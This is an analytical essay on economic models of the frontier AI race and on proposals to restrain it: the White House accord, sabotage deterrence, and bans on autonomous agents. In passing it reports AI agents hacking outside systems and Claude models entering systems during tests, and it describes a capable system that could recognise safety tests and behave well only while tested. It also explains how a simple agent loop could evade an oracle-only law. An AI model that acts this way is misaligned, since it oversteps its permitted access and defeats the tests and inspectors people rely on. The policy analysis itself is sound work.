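| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table, the risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and with enmity. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

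Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is behind or that a rival is close has a reason to drop its precautions. In 2026, the leading developers are nearest to the last column, because outside groups rank their models within days of release. The developers still have some privacy about models they haven't released.

The model can also illustrate how large a lead a developer might need to choose an oracle. Suppose, for illustration, that this choice means a safety level of 0.8. A leader whose rival knows its capability can choose that level without risking being overtaken only if its lead is at least 0.8e. With e and μ at 1, the better of two teams has a lead that large with probability (1 − 0.8)², or 4%, and the best of five almost never does. Halving the enmity reduces the necessary lead to 0.4 and raises the probability to 36% for two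 teams and about 8% for five.

These chances depend heavily on e, which compares a rival's success with a disaster and is easy to misread as a measure of hostility. Suppose a government values its own success at +10, its rival's at −10 and a disaster that kills everyone at −1,000. The rival's success is then 990 points better than a disaster, and its own is 1,010 points better, so e is 1 − 990/1,010, or about 0.02. The two governments may be bitter enemies, but a lead of only 0.016 would be enough for either to choose an oracle. The dangerous race in the first two rows of the table arises only if teams consider losing about as bad as a disaster or don't take the risk of disaster seriously.

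### When rivals can respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and never react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 for a complete pause to 1 for full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's readiness, rises at a constant speed, g, less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with the threshold.

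A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version, a disaster arrives at a constant rate, λ, whenever the leader is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

| Disaster rate | Stable outcomes for firms level with the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both race, or both pace themselves |
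| Above (1 − g)α | Both pace themselves |

With the values from one of their examples (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that both firms get by racing together. If the risk is smaller than that, they would race even if they trusted each other completely. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If the risk is larger than that, avoiding it is worth the lost growth.

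Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to slow down, but a firm that does so while its rival keeps racing loses its lead. Faster safety research makes a given capability less dangerous, and it also lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms keep new models internal for a period L, one can race unnoticed while the other continues at a fraction g of full speed, building a lead of L(1 − g) before the other responds. With a six-month delay and g at 1/2, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside each company could shorten the delay.

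This result differs from the 2013 finding that information is dangerous because the competitors use information differently in the two models. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, and they use information to work out how much safety they must give up. In the newer model, firms can respond to each other, so they use it to catch cheating and deter it by threatening to race in return. The newer model fits developers in 2026 better because they continually watch and respond to each other. The older one may become relevant again near the end of a race, when a team that learns it is about to lose has no time to do anything but rush.

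### A race of 18 months or 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives dates and probabilities for the race. The model covers the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

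When the labs race, each spends half its computing power on this research. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the best single share for all the labs, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model provides no evidence that the real risk is 75%. Gan also adjusted the strength of the contest until racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power. The model's results are the effect of the common rule and the reasons labs would not slow down without one.

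To see those reasons, consider what would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing lab demands a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing lab demands 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 33 times what the common rule requires. The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds. The second term arises because delay lets rivals win the prize.

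| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

A single lab that slowed to the common rule's pace would achieve only 27% of the rule's benefit. Its rivals would also slow down, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, but the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%. The common rule helps less when the starting risk is lower. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule would cut it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

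The common rule nearly halts capability research. It allows labs to spend 0.06% of their computing power on this research, and they still finish in under six years because the model assumes that their computing power doubles every six months regardless. Over 69 months, it grows about 2,900-fold. Investors might not pay for so many chips if the research they were funding had nearly stopped.

Gan also finds that if each lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the same pace even without a rule, because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that in practice findings are published after a delay, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

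In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model, since nothing in the accord changes a term in the formula above.

The estimate of how much audits could improve safety is more informative. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would not fall further because the labs would also raise their research share to 75%, which would offset some of the benefit. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower the chance to about 4%. But labs in this model earn nothing for satisfying customers, so the accord might achieve more than Gan estimates if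 customers abandoned companies that failed their audits.

### Does waiting reduce the danger?

Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether fear of a catastrophe will restrain a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, argues that it won't. Two players are about to finish a powerful AI. If one of them, the leader, releases it, the AI is safe with probability π, which here has nothing to do with Gan's prize share, and ruins both players with probability 1 − π. Their expected results are

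leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D,

where V is the value of a safe AI, S is the follower's share of that value, D is the cost of ruin to each player and I is the leader's investment. The term for ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out, and the size of the catastrophe has no influence on the decision.

Suppose a safe AI is worth 40 to the winner and nothing to the loser, finishing it costs 10, and both players lose 200 if it is unsafe. If the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the leader expects 32 − 40 − 10, or −18, from releasing it. The follower expects −40, so each player would rather release the AI at an expected loss than let the other release it.

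Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 62.5, where the leader breaks even. If the loss from ruin were 400, the region would still begin at 12.5 but would extend to 112.5. A greater catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players release an AI at an expected loss.

A player who trusts itself more than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it believes the rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe, it now expects to lose 60 by following. It would rather release its own AI even if that AI were worth nothing, because it would then expect to lose only 50 by leading. This could apply to companies that say they must stay at the frontier because they are more careful than the others.

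Tan proposes two remedies. One is to guarantee the loser a share of the AI's value. In this example, a share of about 44% would stop either player from releasing the AI too early. The other is a deposit that the leader would lose if it released an AI without independent safety certification. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin to each player, which Tan concedes nobody could pay if ruin meant a global catastrophe.

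Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race unless they lead to such changes. However, OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A limited delay by one company is weak evidence against the prediction, but it suggests that developers respond to danger in ways this model leaves out.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A pausing state takes every precaution and is slower, but it can still win, and if it does, it never loses control.

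Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15% and each has a 42.5% chance of winning safely. If one pauses, it still wins about 18% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12.3%. Pausing has cost that state about 24 percentage points of its chance of a safe win and removed 2.7 points of risk. The sacrifice is worthwhile if

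C ≥ 0.243 / 0.0274 ≈ 8.9,

where C is the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of winning. A state that considers human extinction nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore pause even while its rival races. If both states are already pausing, neither gains by racing once C is above about 1.6.

The papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the effect of waiting. In Tan's model, the rival releases an equally dangerous AI if the player does not, so waiting leaves the chance of ruin unchanged. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that waits might still win with a safer AI, so waiting reduces the chance of ruin and is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be large enough. If a pausing state could never beat a racing one, no state would pause alone, whatever the value of C, which is Tan's result. The same holds for the companies in the first table.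 A careful company never beats a fast one, so a company with a fast rival will not be careful, however bad the disaster would be.

Each assumption fits some developers better than others. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's record-setting model in eight days, so a short pause by either company alone would probably do little to delay dangerous AI. American companies have led Chinese ones by about seven months on average. If the American companies all paused together, they could use some of that time to make their systems safer and still finish first. But it is too optimistic to assume that a winner who pauses poses no risk, because extra time doesn't guarantee that anyone will solve alignment.

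Tan also starts from a race already under way. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, studies the earlier choice of whether to race. According to Tan, it finds that cooperation can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Players who could not reach an agreement during a race may therefore be able to reach one beforehand.

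The result also depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the loser in the moratorium model kept half of what the winner gets, a state would pause against a racing rival once C reached 3.9 instead of 8.9, and a mutual pause would be stable at 0.3 or above. Governments that doubt a lead in AI would be decisive therefore have a much stronger reason to pause.

### People and language models in a race game

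All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Paired volunteers repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize of 100 but could lose everything. The probability of losing everything was the share of choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

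In their planned comparison of the two higher levels of risk, the researchers found no difference in how often people chose Unsafe. The volunteers' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis of 338 players, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and tended to take more risks when they were behind. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the planned results, another experiment would need to confirm them.

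The rules may explain part of the first result, because the first unsafe choice raises the average payoff so much that the difference in risk hardly matters. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always play Safe, they share the prize and each ends with 59. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4, but has a 10% chance of losing it all at the highest level of risk. The average payoff is then about 99, compared with 103 at the 60% level.

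*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

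Most of the models tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people used a wide range. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns. Human players used all 11, but GPT-5-nano played 95% of its games in three of them. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since 52% of its games fitted none of the 11. Instructions also strongly affected the models' choices. Among the models tested with different descriptions of the company's executive, describing the executive as highly willing to take risks rather than very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

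The figures are poor evidence that some models give safety more weight than others. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules of the game and the state of the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state correctly only 22% of the time. They did not run the same full test on the seven models in the table, some of which are small, cheap versions. The effect of the prompts matters more for oracles. If an executive asks a chatbot whether to speed up, the answer may depend mostly on which model the company uses and how the executive describes the company.

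Neither experiment reproduces the danger in the mathematical models, because players who take risks can lose only their own winnings, not their opponent's. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin everyone, or less careful if, as Tan argues, their opponent could ruin them anyway.

### What the models leave out

These models describe safety as a single level, a speed or a share of computing power, and in them a given amount of safety always slows progress by the same amount. None includes the choice between an oracle and an agent as a separate decision. In practice, choosing an oracle slows a developer more in some kinds of work than in others, and least where slow experiments hold up every developer.

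The models also count any AI that stays under control as a success, and the only harm they include in that case is the loser's disappointment. A dictator who used an obedient oracle to design weapons would count as a safe winner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a high value of e could represent other teams' dislike of that outcome, but it would also make those teams take more risks to prevent it. The model does not let a team reduce misuse by limiting what its own system will answer.

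Most of the models end when somebody wins the race. Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best human scientists, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If it does, a careful winner only postpones the risk unless it can stop everyone else from building one. Theft and copying would have a similar effect, because whoever steals the winner's AI need not take the same precautions.

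Companies and governments are also not single players with settled preferences. A president facing an election may care more about the next year than the next decade. A chief executive may want to slow down while investors want growth, and engineers who think a project is too dangerous can resign. Any of these could make a developer more or less careful than a model would predict.

Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most. Governments don't publish how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. If they did, they might exaggerate their fear of catastrophe to get an agreement, or their willingness to race to make a rival give up.

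## Attempts to restrain the race, and whether they separate oracles from agents

A developer that wanted to sell only oracles would need some assurance that its rivals were not building agents. By late 2026, the American government had collected safety promises from six companies. Some strategists had proposed that states sabotage any rival's project that threatened them, and other writers wanted laws that would allow AI tools but forbid highly capable autonomous systems.

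### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord after talking with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies didn't sign.

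The accord gave no dates for its four commitments, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on the deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
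| An internal team that checks those controls | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor that checks them independently | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls must cover hacking, biological threats and chemical threats, and must stop models from entering technical systems in unintended ways. The December statement refers only to "critical areas", as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). Nobody had yet fully defined those areas, according to a Chinese account of the meeting, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026).

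The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI or how capable their models become. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new leading model in the 93 days between the signing and the companies' deadline for hiring an auditor.

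*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks also argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after damage has occurred, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders.

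An agency might not be independent either. The Commerce Department's centre for AI safety is supposed to be independent, but the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

The promises could still do some good. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find that harder if the safety team also reported to an independent committee of the board. By then, according to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during its tests. In the first three, the models had an internet connection that the company didn't know about, and an auditor who tested for one might have found it.

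The accord treats oracles and agents alike. A text-only system would more easily meet the rule about entering other systems, but its developer would still need the same team, auditor and committee. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. If the company intends its agents to write code all night without supervision, the auditor can approve the controls without asking whether an oracle would have been safer.

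A company that kept these promises would lose little if a rival broke them. It would have paid for an auditor and perhaps delayed a few releases, but it could otherwise develop AI as fast as before. The accord is therefore easy to keep, but for the same reason Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race.

Stricter rules may follow. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to advise the government. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

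### Agreeing with competitors and with China

Companies that agreed with each other to slow down might break antitrust law, which restricts such agreements because customers can end up with worse products or higher prices when competitors stop competing. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September 2026).

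The companies' later behaviour doesn't look much like a conspiracy to slow down, since they kept releasing stronger models. An explicit agreement to sell only oracles would be much easier to challenge, because the companies would be jointly refusing to supply coding agents that customers pay large sums for.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might clarify, for instance, that rivals can share a method for containing agents but can't agree on release dates. A law that banned certain agents would avoid most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't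 need an agreement with its competitors.

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had refused despite progress at his summit with Xi. One argument for refusing is that joint research could reveal some of the methods behind the American lead. Another is that the United States would have trouble checking whether China kept to an agreement.

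Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cooperation can be much narrower than a treaty limiting AI. Two rivals could develop ways to prevent severe misuse, and both would benefit even if neither trusted the other. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on some matters during the Cold War. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a government that races because it expects its rival to race may give that rival a reason to do so.

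### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of restraint that doesn't depend on promises. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

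Suppose a state learns from its spies that a rival is close to superintelligence. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI may endanger everyone if it doesn't, so the state has a strong reason to stop the project. It might begin covertly, with an insider who corrupts the training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the building. The rival can foresee this, so it has less reason to start such a project.

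Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position. The attacker has an advantage because it needs to find only one weakness in a project that must run for months and may depend on a single power station. To make the position more stable, they suggest that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are undecided about the plan, accept that it could buy time for alignment research.

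Restraining a rival depends on knowing what it is doing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are dangerous, and a spy agency flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. A false alarm matters far more if the response is a missile strike than if it is sabotage of a training run, which costs money but probably kills no one.

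Covert methods may also stop working. A well-funded project could use its own AI to find and fix the flaws a hacker would exploit. If cyberattacks and insiders both became useless, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, only missiles would be left. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there, and the rival might have nuclear weapons.

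States would also have to know where the red line was. An invasion is usually obvious, but AI improves gradually, and a state may not know that it has gone too far until it is attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* pays particular attention to AI research that runs without people, but even that line is open to dispute. Claude already writes most of its own code and has sped up Anthropic's research. A rival could see this as proof that Anthropic had crossed the line, while the company could point out that people still direct the work. Nuclear powers have tolerated some uncertainty about what would provoke one another, but they can at least count one another's missiles.

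Even successful deterrence might last only a few years. The threat works best against large data centres, but better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If that number halved every eight months, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years. Smaller projects are easier to hide and to spread across many sites.

An oracle would get little protection from this arrangement. A rival that feared losing control of AI altogether might tolerate an oracle with no goals of its own, but a rival that feared domination would still worry about an oracle that could find weaknesses in its codes or design better weapons. Rivals also couldn't distinguish an oracle from an agent by satellite, because both would run in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A red line at automated research would restrict agents more than oracles, but a rival would need spies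 to find out whether a company had crossed it.

The threat of sabotage could make agents more attractive. A data centre under constant cyberattack needs a defence that responds in seconds, and an oracle advising a security team may be too slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a related worry that states would train AI to seek power over their adversaries, though they note that states might do this even without MAIM.

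A state that held back while its rival hid a project could lose the entire advantage of building advanced AI first. It would have no inspectors to appeal to, and its only remedy would be to find the project in time and attack it.

### Permitting tools and barring autonomous general systems

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, describes the dangerous kind of AI as combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow tools that are strong in one or two of these but, at least for now, bar developers from building highly capable systems that are strong in all three.

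At the port, a program that controls one crane may be autonomous and very good at its job, but it cannot do anything else. A chatbot that advises the director about cranes, contracts and staff illness is general and intelligent, but it leaves him to act on the advice. An agent that rebooks ships, writes to the haulage firms and changes the crews' shifts is autonomous, general and intelligent. It is the only one of the three that could replace the director, and the one he would find hardest to stop if it went wrong.

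The main limit Aguirre proposes is on computing power, with a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cap on running a model equals about 100,000 of these chips at full speed. At that rate, they would reach the training cap in about 116 days.

He would also make developers of highly capable autonomous general systems liable for harm even without proof of negligence, and treat the makers of safer tools more leniently. Unlike the White House accord, this would give companies a financial reason to choose an oracle. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $10 billion a year but had a 1% yearly chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected liability would be $20 billion a year, so the developer would do better to sell something else. But if the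 developer owned only $500 billion, it could pay no more than that, so its expected cost would be $5 billion a year and it would still profit by building the agent. Liability therefore deters companies least from the largest disasters, which is one reason to have a cap as well.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio and two colleagues focused instead on systems that choose plans by how well they serve a long-term goal. A sufficiently capable system of this kind might recognise a safety test and behave well until it ended, so testing could not show that the system was safe. They proposed that governments stop developers from building the most capable of these systems and require reports on how developers train their systems. Under this rule, a text-only system could count as an agent if it chose its words to bring about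 a long-term goal. The rule comes closer to defining an oracle by its motivation, while a rule about autonomy depends more on what people let the system do.

The case for such rules is that people could keep much of what they want from AI. A tool can help find a drug or explain a contract, and a person then decides what to do with the answer. Legislators might also agree more easily on limits to autonomy than on which values an autonomous AI should have. In 2019, Byrnes made a similar argument for stopping at oracles.

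Critics can object that a strict rule would take away products that companies already depend on. Coding agents had only just gone on sale when Aguirre published his essay, but by late 2026 they were a large business, and the best of them combined all three properties to a considerable degree. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so legislators would have to decide whether a program that works for ten hours and then stops is more autonomous than one that works for ten minutes and starts again every morning.

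A ban on agents does little to prevent misuse. A spy agency could still use a permitted oracle to learn how to read its rival's messages, and a terrorist could use one to help choose a pathogen. The cap on computing power would limit an oracle's capability, but the owners of an oracle within the cap would still need separate controls on what it may answer.

### A page of code

If a law permitted oracles and banned agents, an engineer could evade it with a short program that gives the model a goal and prompts it for a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model again, until the model outputs a message that it has finished. A competent programmer could write this in an afternoon, and could also put Bengio's Predictor inside such a loop. The model itself would not change, so an inspector who compared its file before and after would find no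 difference.

The loop works better with more reliable models, so the best oracles are the easiest to turn into agents. If a model chooses the right command 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. This helps explain why Auto-GPT failed in 2023 while similar programs work now.

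An inspector could run each model in a standard agent loop and measure the longest task it can complete. This would test what the model could do as an agent, whatever its owner was using it for. But a highly capable general oracle would probably do well on the test. A law that banned every model that passed would also ban many of the oracles it was supposed to permit, and leave mainly weak or narrow tools.

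Training records are more promising. Training a good coding agent on huge numbers of practice tasks leaves logs, test environments and bills for computing power. An inspector with access to the company could look for these, and engineers who worked on the training could report it. The method would catch a developer that trained an agent deliberately but miss one that trained an ordinary question-answerer and added the loop later.

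Inspectors could instead examine how a company uses its model. If a laboratory agreed to keep its model on sealed computers, inspectors could check the cables and look for programs that carry out the model's answers. This might work for a few government laboratories. It would be much harder for a company with millions of customers. The model could run in one country while a program on a customer's laptop in another carried out its answers, and the company would see only a series of questions.

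Limits on computing power are easier to verify, since few companies make advanced chips and a large data centre needs a lot of electricity. But the same chips can train an oracle or an agent. Aguirre's caps on computing power are the part of his plan that is most practical to verify, and they would apply to both kinds of system.

### When a rival cheats

A company that gave up agents would lose sales immediately, even if no rival cheated. If a rival secretly used agents for research, the company would also fall behind in capability. In the earlier example with fast experiments, the company with agents doubled its capability every two months, while the company with an oracle took seven. If the two started level, the cheater would have the following lead by the time inspectors caught it.

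| Time before inspectors catch the cheater | Its capability compared with the honest company's |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 2.1 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 times |
| 14 months | 32 times |

An honest company might accept the risk if inspectors came every month, but probably not if they came once a year. It would also want to know what would happen to a company that cheated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions would not take away what the cheater had learned, and a cheater that expected to gain a decisive advantage might not care about them. States could threaten to sabotage the project instead, but that would renew the danger of escalation.

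Cheating gives a much smaller advantage if slow experiments hold everyone up. In the earlier example where each experiment takes four days, a round of research takes about five days with an oracle and four with an agent. The cheater then works only about 25% faster, and after 14 months it is 1.4 times as capable as the honest company instead of 32 times. A cap on computing power could slow experiments like this. It would not help inspectors identify companies that were secretly using agents, but it would reduce what those companies could gain before anyone found out.
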